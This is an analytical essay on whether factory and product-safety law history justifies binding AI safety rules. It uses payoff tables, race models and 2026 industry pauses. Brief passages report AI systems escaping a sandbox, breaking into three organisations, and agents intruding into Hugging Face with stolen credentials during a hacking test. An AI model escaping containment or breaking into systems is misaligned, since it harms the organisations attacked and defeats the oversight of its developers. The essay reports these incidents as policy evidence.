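# Do labour and safety laws show that AI development needs binding rules?

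## The argument from factory law to AI law, and what must be true for it to work

Many supporters of mandatory AI safety rules argue from the history of labour and product safety law. They say that in cotton mills, potteries, early steamboats and the medicine trade, competition put whichever business spent most on protecting people at a disadvantage, and the harm stopped only when a law bound all the competitors at once. They argue that AI companies now compete in the same way and need the same kind of law. This reasoning goes back at least to the 1840s. Some critics doubt that law stopped the harm in those industries, and others accept the history but doubt that it applies to AI.

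In December 2026, Dario Amodei and David Sacks are prominent voices on opposite sides of the American dispute over binding AI rules. Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay on 30 November asking Congress to require testing and let the government block dangerous models. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation bent to serve the firms it governs, often against smaller rivals. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, compared the two positions and noted that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first such essay without a new law. Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to legislate, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their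 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), while Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are obvious examples today. A firm that adapts another company's model to handle hospital bills is not a frontier developer. Sacks's complaint is partly about how the rules would affect small custom models of that kind.

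A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce with a penalty, an order or a refusal of permission. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no authority can enforce as such. One example is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits, and calls the approach self-regulatory. Self-regulation means that an industry writes and polices its own standards, with or without sanctions. Both the accord and Amodei's proposals include third-party audits, in which a body that the company does not control examines its safety practice, but they differ on whether anyone should be able to compel these audits.

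A race to the bottom is competition in which each firm or state cuts protection because its rivals do or might, leaving them all with less protection than they would choose together. This definition is narrower than everyday use. A company that skips a test because it thinks the test is useless isn't in a race to the bottom, even if it is reckless.

### Factory hands, potters and hockey players

John Stuart Mill made the argument in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), in a chapter on the limits of laissez-faire, the doctrine that government should leave business alone. He supposed that factory hands worked ten hours a day and that a general cut to nine would cost them little or no pay. Even then, he thought, they would not simply start working nine. Suppose, for illustration, that the day's wage is 30 pence. A man who stops after nine hours while everyone else works ten earns only 27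 pence, and he may also lose his job. If everyone else stops after nine and the day's wage stays at 30 pence, a man who works a tenth hour earns a little over 33. He therefore earns more by working ten hours whatever the others do, and the extra hour pays most when nearly everyone else stops at nine.

Mill expected a nine-hour day kept only by custom to break down. Some workers would choose to work the extra hour, the rest would soon have to, and everyone would end up back at ten hours for the old wage. A law with a penalty prevents this by assuring each worker that the others will also keep to nine hours. Mill claimed less for the example than people who cite it sometimes do. He said he wasn't recommending such a law, and he thought it was an open factual question in each trade whether shorter hours would leave wages and markets intact. He also meant the law in his example to carry out what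 the workers had already decided they wanted, not to overrule anybody's judgement.

In Mill's example the competitors are workers, and the law protects the same people it restrains. Fifteen years later, in 1863, employers asked for a law to restrain themselves when twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, signed a memorial, or formal petition, about child labour in their trade. They deplored its evils, said that no agreement between manufacturers could prevent them, and asked for legislation. Marx quotes the memorial in a footnote to the chapter on the working day in *Capital Volume One*. He uses it to argue that the good or ill will of the individual owner hardly matters, since competition forces long hours on kind and unkind owners alike.

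The potters resemble the AI companies more closely than Mill's factory hands do, because they were firms asking for a law over their own industry, where other people bore the risk. That is also a reason to treat their request with some suspicion. Marx describes the signatories as owners of extensive works, and a big pottery could perhaps do without child workers more easily than a small one. So a law might have suited the signatories for less charitable reasons than the ones they gave, though we can't tell from the memorial alone.

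The same footnote also has an opposite case, in which small firms wanted a common rule as protection from big firms, the reverse of what Sacks expects from AI law. Cotton manufacturers in Blackburn agreed among themselves to run short hours for a fixed period ending in 1871. According to Marx, the richer mills used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones, whose owners then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and offered money towards it. Who gains from a rule evidently depends on the trade and on the rule.

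Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied strategy and bargaining, applied the argument to sport. His 1973 paper on hockey helmets, concealed weapons and daylight saving starts from a magazine report on why professional players went bareheaded even after one of them had suffered a severe head injury. Some believed helmets slightly reduced their performance, and some feared ridicule. One player thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did, and expected that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Schelling works out, for groups of any size, how many players must wear helmets before the wearers are better off than when nobody wore one, even if the rest stay bareheaded. Wearers are worse off until they reach that number, after which they gain, but the holdouts gain more.

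A Financial Express opinion piece makes the same argument about AI. If OpenAI spends another six months safety-testing its next model while Anthropic or Google carries on at full speed, OpenAI could lose its technological lead. If the same rules apply to every frontier developer, the piece argues, safety "ceases to be a competitive disadvantage".

### The argument in numbers

In this example, two developers each decide whether to test a new model carefully or hastily. The table gives one developer's earnings in arbitrary units, and the same table applies to its rival.

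| Dilemma | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 3 |
| Developer is hasty | 10 | 5 |

If its rival is careful, a developer earns 10 by being hasty and 8 by being careful. If its rival is hasty, it earns 5 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. Haste earns it 2 more either way, so it doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. Both developers end up hasty and earn 5 each, although they could have earned 8 each if both had been careful. Economists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. It is a kind of collective action problem, in which each party makes the best choice for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had chosen jointly.

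A law that penalises haste lowers both figures in the bottom row by the expected penalty. If that penalty is above 2, care is the better choice in both columns. With an expected penalty of 3, for instance, haste earns 7 against a careful rival and 2 against a hasty one. Both developers then test carefully and earn 8 each, and neither pays a penalty.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authority catches the offender. If it catches one hasty developer in four, then

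0.25 × fine > 2, so fine > 8.

That is already as much as a careful developer earns. If the authority catches only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20, twice the most that anybody in the table makes, and a firm can't pay what it doesn't have. A law with a frightening fine and hardly any inspectors may therefore change nothing. (The sum also assumes that firms weigh a small chance of a big loss coolly, which some don't.)

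Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell a product until an authority has accepted evidence of its safety. If a blocked model earns nothing, an examiner who catches hasty testing more than 40% of the time makes care the better choice, even without a fine. Against a hasty rival, care earns 3 and haste earns 5 if the model is approved, so with a 40% chance of being blocked, haste also earns 3 on average. The examiner has to be able to tell careful testing from hasty testing, and will sometimes delay a model that was tested well.

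Schelling's question about numbers also matters here, because a law rarely covers everyone. If the table is extended to five developers, with each earning 1.25 more for every careful rival, a lone careful developer still earns 3, five careful ones earn 8 each, and five hasty ones earn 5 each. A law that binds only two of the five leaves those two with 4.25 each, less than the 5 they earned with no law. A law that binds three leaves them with 5.5 each, more than they earned with no law, while the two outside it earn 8.75 each. A partial law can therefore leave the firms it binds better off, but it also gives each of them a reason to want to be outside it.

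Those figures cover the companies' earnings but not the public's safety, which may follow a different pattern. A mill that broke the hours law mostly hurt its own workers. But Amodei worries, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that "the defection of one company" puts the public at risk even if most of the others operate safely. If he is right, having four careful developers out of five doesn't give the public four-fifths of the safety it would have if all five were careful.

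The two developers can also escape their dilemma without a law, because real companies face the same choice repeatedly. Each developer could promise to test carefully until the other cheats, and to test hastily from then on. Cheating then gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round. If *d* is the chance after each round that there will be another, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is better when 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is more than 2, which means *d* is above 0.4. So even rivals who are always tempted to cheat can keep an agreement, provided that each can see what the other does and neither expects the competition to end soon. A developer who believes that the next model could settle the whole competition has less reason to keep such a promise.

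So far, a firm has earned more by being hasty, whatever its rival does. Now consider a second case in which two figures change. A hasty firm with a careful rival earns only 7, perhaps because customers and good engineers leave, and a careful firm with a hasty rival earns 4.

| Assurance | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 4 |
| Developer is hasty | 7 | 5 |

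The best choice now depends on the rival. Care beats haste by 8 to 7 if the rival is careful, and haste beats care by 5 to 4 if it isn't. Two outcomes are stable, both developers careful and both hasty, and which one they reach depends on trust. If *q* is the chance that the rival is careful, care earns 4 + 4*q* on average and haste earns 5 + 2*q*, so care is better for a developer that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful (*q* above one half). Published test results, or outside evaluators who can see into both companies, might be enough to create that belief. A law would also work, and it could be milder than before, since any expected penalty above 1 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. But because a law is only one of several remedies in this case, showing that it would work doesn't show that it is needed.

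It can be hard to tell which table applies. If a helmet really makes a hockey player perform worse, he is in the dilemma and will take it off whenever the rules allow. If he mostly fears looking timid among players without helmets, he is in the assurance case and will be content to wear one once the others do. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979 only for players entering the league, and by then most players already wore one. That looks more like a changing custom than a dilemma that a rule solved, although a spate of injuries could also have changed the custom.

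In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives arguments for both tables. He calls the race to the bottom "very real", but he also describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful practice attracts recruits and customers and so pushes other companies to copy it. He says that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this effect is as strong as he believes, it makes care more profitable relative to haste and moves the industry from the dilemma towards the assurance case, where the need for law is weaker. His evidence is weak because it is his own account of his own company's recruiting, but a critic of binding rules could fairly cite it against him.

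### Five conditions

For the old argument to support a binding rule for AI, five things must be true.

1. Competition rewards cutting safety. A developer that tests less must gain more in customers, investment or lead time than it loses in trust, lawsuits and staff.
2. A common floor leaves people better off. A safety floor is a minimum standard of care that every competitor must meet, and the harm it prevents must be worth more than the benefits it delays or rules out.
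3. Promises do not hold. Otherwise the developers could reach the same place by agreement.
4. The rule reaches every rival that matters, so that the careful don't simply lose ground to those outside it.
5. Somebody can check the rule at a bearable cost.

In some markets, competition doesn't reward cutting safety. A mine owner who lets the roof props rot may have to offer higher pay to get anyone to work underground. This extra pay for a more dangerous job is called a compensating wage difference, and where it is large enough, safety is the cheaper policy. Workers' compensation laws can have the same effect by making employers pay for work injuries regardless of fault, usually through insurance, without specifying how to prevent them. AI developers feel some pressure of this kind from customers and staff, but they lose time by being careful. Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to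 the next model's training, and Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this very substantial when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". His company chose the delay with no law in place, so the time lost to caution can be significant but doesn't always deter a developer.

The argument depends more than supporters tend to notice on the requirement that people end up better off, because nothing in the dilemma table is specific to safety. Two airlines that would both like high fares face the same payoffs. Each gains by undercutting the other, both end up poorer, and both would welcome a law that fixed the price. But passengers gain from the price war, so the airlines' shared interest does not justify such a law. A race between sellers is a public problem only when it removes something worth keeping. If extra safety tests catch nothing that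 matters, a joint limit on how fast AI developers move is close to a cartel. Sacks therefore addresses the right question when he argues that the danger is overblown, suggesting in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear "is becoming a panic".

Supporters also have to grant that minimum standards can be set too high. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants strict tests for AI models but complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation. He repeats a point he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well.

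Whether promises hold depends on which payoff table applies, how long the rivals expect to keep dealing with each other, and how well they can monitor each other. In the dilemma, even a developer that sincerely wants everyone to be careful will break its promise and rush its testing if it expects only one more round and no penalty. The potters said much the same about themselves.

A law's reach can be limited both at home and abroad. Inside the United States, a single state can bind the companies that do business there, and Amodei's earlier essay mentions transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported. Congress can then undo such laws by preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Abroad, an American statute doesn't directly govern a Chinese laboratory. Stanton reports that Amodei would pair domestic rules with export controls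 on chips and a block on China's remote access to data centres, to keep China too far behind to matter. In the five-developer example, he proposes to reduce the number of serious competitors as well as regulate those that remain. The history of factories offers little evidence on whether export controls would achieve this.

Factory inspectors could check compliance by looking at the clock and counting the children in a mill. The Financial Express piece points out that engineers can test an aircraft against known standards, whereas a model may gain new capabilities as its makers scale it up, so a regulator may be certifying a system that is still changing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, also told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is becoming harder to understand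 why they do what they do.

The dilemma table also gives a number for "bearable" costs. Each developer gains 3 when both move from haste to care, so a rule that costs each more than 3 leaves them worse off than the race did. Both could bear a fixed cost of 1, but a rival a quarter of their size, with a quarter of the gain, would gain only 0.75 and so lose overall, which is the arithmetic behind Sacks's charge about fixed costs. These figures leave out the benefit to people outside the companies, which might justify a cost that no company would accept for its own sake.

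The consequences depend on which condition fails. If promises hold, the law is merely unnecessary. If the rule doesn't cover the rivals that matter, it can leave the companies that obey it worse off than having no rule, as the two-out-of-five case showed. If nobody can check compliance, honest developers will bear the rule's burden and dishonest ones won't, which intensifies the competition the rule was supposed to reduce.

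### Two reasons for safety law that need no race

A good deal of safety law has nothing to do with rivals undercutting each other, and it would make sense even for a monopoly.

One reason is externalities, or harms to people outside the transaction that causes them. In the example, even a developer with no rival would test hastily, because it would save 2 while strangers bore the expected harm of 6. Someone harmed by a cyberattack that a badly tested model made possible may never have bought anything from the developer. Such victims can't switch to another company, or demand higher pay for the risk as miners can.

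The other is buyers' ignorance. A passenger on a steamboat can't inspect the boiler. If customers can't tell a well-tested product from a badly tested one, they won't pay extra for the testing, and the seller gets nothing back for doing it. This gives a monopolist the same reason to skimp as competing firms have. Competition can make the problem worse, because when buyers can compare prices but not safety, careful sellers lose trade to cheaper ones, and buyers' ignorance starts a race.

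Each of these grounds for regulation calls for a different remedy. Making the company pay for the damage can deal with harm to outsiders, as long as someone can trace the damage and the company can afford it. Honest labels or a trusted certificate may deal with ignorance. A dilemma between rivals needs something that binds them all at the same time, because a company that moves first on its own loses. The grounds also differ in how much a law can achieve when it doesn't bind foreign companies. A rule against harm to outsiders still does some good, since it prevents the harm that domestic companies would have caused, unless customers move to the foreign ones. A rule meant only to free companies from each other's pressure may do very little if the strongest pressure comes from abroad.

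Much of the present case for AI law mixes these grounds, as Amodei's does. In an earlier essay, he compares AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and calls for a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. His reason is that all of these are useful technologies that can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. That would hold even if there were only one AI company in the world. His line about the defection of one company is also mainly about harm to outsiders, since it supports covering every developer whether or not the careful ones would otherwise follow the careless one. His remark about what would be lost in a six-week delay, however, describes pressure between rivals. Showing that competition doesn't stop AI companies from being careful would therefore damage only the part of his case that rests on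 a race. A critic would still have to answer the part about harm to outsiders.

### What an analogy can prove

A historical comparison can show that a mechanism has worked under stated conditions. Suppose mill owners couldn't limit hours by agreement but did once there were inspectors and penalties, and their industry survived. That one case would refute the claims that such laws never work and that they always ruin the trade.

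The comparison with factory law isn't enough to establish that AI meets the conditions. That takes evidence of what AI companies lose by testing longer, whether they have kept their promises so far, who their rivals are and what an outside examiner can find out. The comparison also doesn't show how large the benefit of binding rules would be. Nor can a historical case be applied to AI before checking whether the law caused the change. A practice may fade after a law because of the law, or because machines changed, wages rose and families stopped sending children to work. If the practice was already dying out when the law passed, the precedent supports the argument for AI rules much less than people want it to.

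Both sides also choose their examples selectively. People who want AI law cite aviation and medicines, where the agencies are famous and most passengers and patients survive, and seldom mention statutes that went unenforced. Opponents just as freely pick laws that failed. A safety law's success, or its failure for lack of inspectors, doesn't show that AI law must turn out the same way. The useful information in either case is which conditions held and which didn't.

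The choice of comparison can also decide the policy before anyone has argued for it. If an AI model is like an aircraft, it seems natural to let companies build it and certify it before release, but if it is like weapons-grade nuclear material, making it is already dangerous and a check before release comes too late. Amodei prefers the aircraft comparison only for "the current stage", and says that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, look more like weaponizable nuclear materials. A legislator who accepts the aircraft precedent today would need a way to tell when it no longer applies.

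## Whether AI developers are in such a race

The argument from factory law applies only if a developer gains more than it loses by cutting safety. Several researchers have modelled when this would happen. Their models show which facts matter, but they can't prove that AI developers are in a race to the bottom, because each assumes part of what needs to be proved. Some of the relevant facts became known in 2026, when developers paused training, shelved a model and said publicly what they were losing by being cautious.

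### The fastest team wins

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

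Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can just overtake it by choosing *s* − *g*, and overtaking is then worth *s* − *g* to the rival. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival stays behind only if that is at least as much, which means

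*s* ≤ *g*/*e*.

So the leader takes precautions up to *g*/*e* and no further, and the probability of disaster is 1 − *g*/*e*. (If the gap is bigger than the enmity, the leader can take full precautions and there is no disaster.)

If the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, a leader that took full precautions would tempt its rival to overtake. The rival could win with a safety of 0.8, which is worth 0.8 to it, while staying behind is worth only 0.5. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4, where overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.2 to the rival, and a disaster follows 60% of the time. With a gap of 0.4, that falls to 20%. In this model, disaster is more likely when the leaders are close together, which is how Amodei describes the American industry.

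Enmity also affects the risk. If it were 1 in the same example, the chance of disaster would be 80%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers who promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. Such a promise makes losing the race less bad, so it reduces enmity without changing anyone's safety rules.

The oddest result is that more information raises the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and neither knows its rival's capability or its own. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.75. A team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins almost 60% of the time, but one in ten of those wins ends in disaster, so its expected payoff falls to about 0.74. Neither team therefore cuts safety, and there is no disaster. If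 both teams learn the two capabilities before they choose, the formula above applies, and averaging over all the possible gaps gives a 42% chance of disaster. A team gains from cutting safety only when doing so is likely to change who wins, and a team that can see a rival right behind it knows that it would.

With five teams, not knowing about capabilities lowers the risk much less. The chance of disaster is 60% if no team knows anything about capabilities, compared with 67% if every team knows everything about them. The result concerns only knowledge of capability, which a public ranking of models provides, so it is not an argument against letting outsiders check a developer's safety practices.

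The model is harsh because every precaution slows a team down and the winner takes everything. A developer would have less reason to cut safety work that also made its product more reliable, and so easier to sell. The teams in the model also choose only once, so none can slow down in response to another.

### What the 2026 models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a flat-out race. The risk of a disaster that hits both firms depends on how far the more advanced one is above a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Equally advanced firms may both pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race when they are well above it, perhaps because waiting for safety to catch up would then take too long. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience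 all favour pausing. If the danger is low and the firms are impatient enough, they race for ever.

Danger can therefore restrain a race, provided the firms expect to suffer from the disaster themselves. Mill owners and potters did not face that risk when they employed children. AI developers would suffer from a loss of control that ruined everybody, but much less from a cyberattack on somebody else's hospital.

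Information has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where hidden capabilities make pausing harder to sustain because a firm can't respond to a move it doesn't see. Whether openness about capability helps therefore depends on whether the developers expect further rounds. The same expectation determined whether promises could hold in the two-developer example.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) quantifies how much a developer's own exposure to disaster matters. Two players each work either safely or unsafely throughout. If both are safe, each expects 59 points, while a safe player facing an unsafe one expects 5.4. An unsafe player gets 121.6 against a safe rival or 68 against an unsafe one, but only if it escapes the disaster that its own unsafe work may cause. When the risk of that disaster is 30%, unsafe work yields an average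 of 85 or 48 points, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the players are in the dilemma. At 60%, the averages fall to 49 and 27, so each player does best by copying the other, which is the assurance case. Safe work is the better choice whatever the rival does only when the risk is above about 92%.

So two developers who disagree about the danger may have different incentives. If others are careful, a developer that puts the risk to itself at 60% will be careful too, but one that puts it at 30% won't be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing isn't in a country's own interest once its government counts the added risks and the chance of provoking its opponent to race too.

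The number of competitors matters in most of these models. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. Gan's model instead gives each developer its own computing power, so adding a developer doesn't reduce the others' computing power.

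Gan's model follows three developers from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the final stakes of all three. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value.

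Gan then works out how much hazard (the risk of catastrophe, added up over time) a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts it. If the three decided together, 0.25% would be enough, since all they lose is a month's discount on their future profits. A developer deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the figure to 0.75%. It also wants to be early for the sake of the prize. A month's lead improves its odds against each rival by about 7.5%, it has two rivals, and the prize is half of what is at stake, so the total is

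3 × 0.25% + 2 × 0.5 × 7.5% = 8.25%.

A developer in the race therefore accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes at least 33 times as much hazard as the three developers would require if they decided together.

| Gan's main case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving first brings no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
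| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Taking away the prize first closes 91% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. If each developer must first count all the hazard that its own research adds, taking away the prize closes only 39% of the difference. The average of the two is 65%. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates pursues a given prize three times as hard.

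These figures rest on assumptions about the AI race, not measurements of it. Gan assumes that developers put half their computing power into capability, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level would make them choose that. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the difference on average. Below about 12%, no contest, however strong, can produce the assumed race. The model also leaves out the revenue that developers earn along the way, so it doesn't account for customers rewarding careful developers.

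Despite these doubts, restraint by one developer appears to achieve less than a rule that binds all of them. When only one of Gan's three developers slows to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three. Under other assumptions about the prize, the rivals can even speed up slightly in response to a small slowdown.

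### Why drug makers seldom race to the bottom

Many industries reward the first company to market without falling into a race to the bottom. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses drug makers as an example. Testing a medicine is slow and expensive, and a company gains a lot by reaching the market before its rivals. But it needs approval before it can sell a drug, and if the drug proves harmful, it loses customers and pays damages. Regulation, markets and liability together remove most of the reward for skimping on testing.

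AI developers face the first two of these in a weak form. Customers leave a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, but have less reason to leave one that helps a stranger attack someone else. Courts can already hold a developer liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep that liability but doesn't think it is enough alone. A developer probably couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

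Unlike new drugs, AI models need no pre-market approval in the United States. In August 2026 the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release, but the accord that followed in September is voluntary. Drug makers also have patents, so one that takes another year over its trials usually keeps the exclusive right to its molecule, whereas an AI developer that takes another year will probably find several rivals selling something as good.

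The drug industry's record is weak evidence against regulating AI, because that record is partly the result of regulation. But the record does show that rivalry and high stakes aren't enough to produce a race to the bottom.

Askell and her co-authors also say that competitors cooperate more easily when they trust each other, when they share the gains from cooperating and the harm from failing to, when a company that cooperates alone loses little, and when one that cheats gains little. The evidence from 2026 bears on how large that loss and gain are.

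### Evidence that competition squeezes safety

The best-known report of shorter testing appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. People familiar with the tests said OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That could be true, so shorter tests alone don't prove there is a race. Proof would require evidence that OpenAI skipped a test its own staff thought worth doing so that it could match a rival's release date.

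In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the state's AI safety bill, argues that competition pushes AI developers to cut safety testing. In his example, company A spends six months on testing, while company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so next time it also spends three months, then two, then one. Bores says this is already happening, but he gives no figures for any company. Even without a law, companies would stop cutting once shorter tests let through faults that cost them more than a late launch would. His argument still holds if they stop at a lower level of testing than they would choose together, which is plausible.

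The employees of these companies are better placed to know whether they are in a race. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to deliberately slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's newsletter *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei, company co-founders and chief scientists among the signatories. According to the newsletter, some critics called the letter regulatory capture or virtue signalling, and others found it naive about China. Another criticism was that the industry could in theory stop the work itself, but this holds only if there is no race. Each Staffordshire potter could also have stopped employing children without a law, but competitors who kept employing them would have had an advantage.

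Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours (Fortune, 2026), and both have since acknowledged that they lose ground to rivals when they slow down. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, say its September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They also say that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing what standards its rivals apply, which is the difficulty in the assurance case.

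Companies that want a particular law have a reason to say such things. In June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The companies' actions over the following months are better evidence than their statements.

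### The pauses of 2026

AI developers have paused training or releases several times. On 18 August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, attributed the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI runs such models. A day later Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, although he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. By 2 September Anthropic had also announced a training pause. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

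Anthropic's delay of its next training run from November to January is the most informative of these pauses because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Most of the earlier pauses came after an accident or an escape, when even a developer with no competitors would have stopped to find out what had gone wrong.

If this were a simple dilemma, rivals should have taken advantage of each pause, but some evidence suggests that they followed instead. Anthropic's pause came about two weeks after OpenAI's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. The day before, Siddiqui (2026) had reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival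 developers. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards on 30 November, within hours of Amodei's essay.

These were fairly easy tests, though. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, so it had reasons of its own to stop in August. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing its pause, so the pause slowed its later models but didn't keep its newest one off the market. Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of chips gives up less than it seems to by training more slowly, since it can use the chips to serve paying customers.

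An older case looks more like Bores's example. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. Claude came out in March 2023, so the delay included November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. OpenAI may not have been reacting to Anthropic, but a careful company can lose its place to a rival that isn't trying to exploit the delay.

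What rivals do during the current six-week pause won't be clear until January. If they keep to their own schedules, they will have gained about six weeks on Anthropic. If one of them postpones a training run without an accident to explain it, that will be much better evidence of mutual restraint than anything from August. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the pause is real. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished the first stage of training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Others replied that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capability to safety work, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

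Amodei's account of recruits and customers who reward safety supports the same conclusion as the pauses, but it has a weakness that he partly admits. He says the effect is strongest for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic's example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice as their reason for joining because they want to fit in. He reports that outside evaluators haven't received the full access they were promised, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, rivalry has already weakened a safety measure that both companies wanted to adopt.

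None of the pauses disproves a race to the bottom, since a company can pause and still be less careful than it would be if its rivals had to pause too. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let developers take that time without losing commercial advantage. Acting alone, Anthropic paused for six weeks. Some of that difference may be rhetoric, and some may reflect what Anthropic thought this model needed. But if even a quarter of it is due to rivals, competition is preventing months of safety work that Anthropic would like to do. That is enough for the first condition to hold at least partly, though the evidence comes largely from companies describing themselves.

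### Telling a race from carelessness

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The break-in is weaker evidence of a race than people often suppose. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and noticed this only after the break-in.

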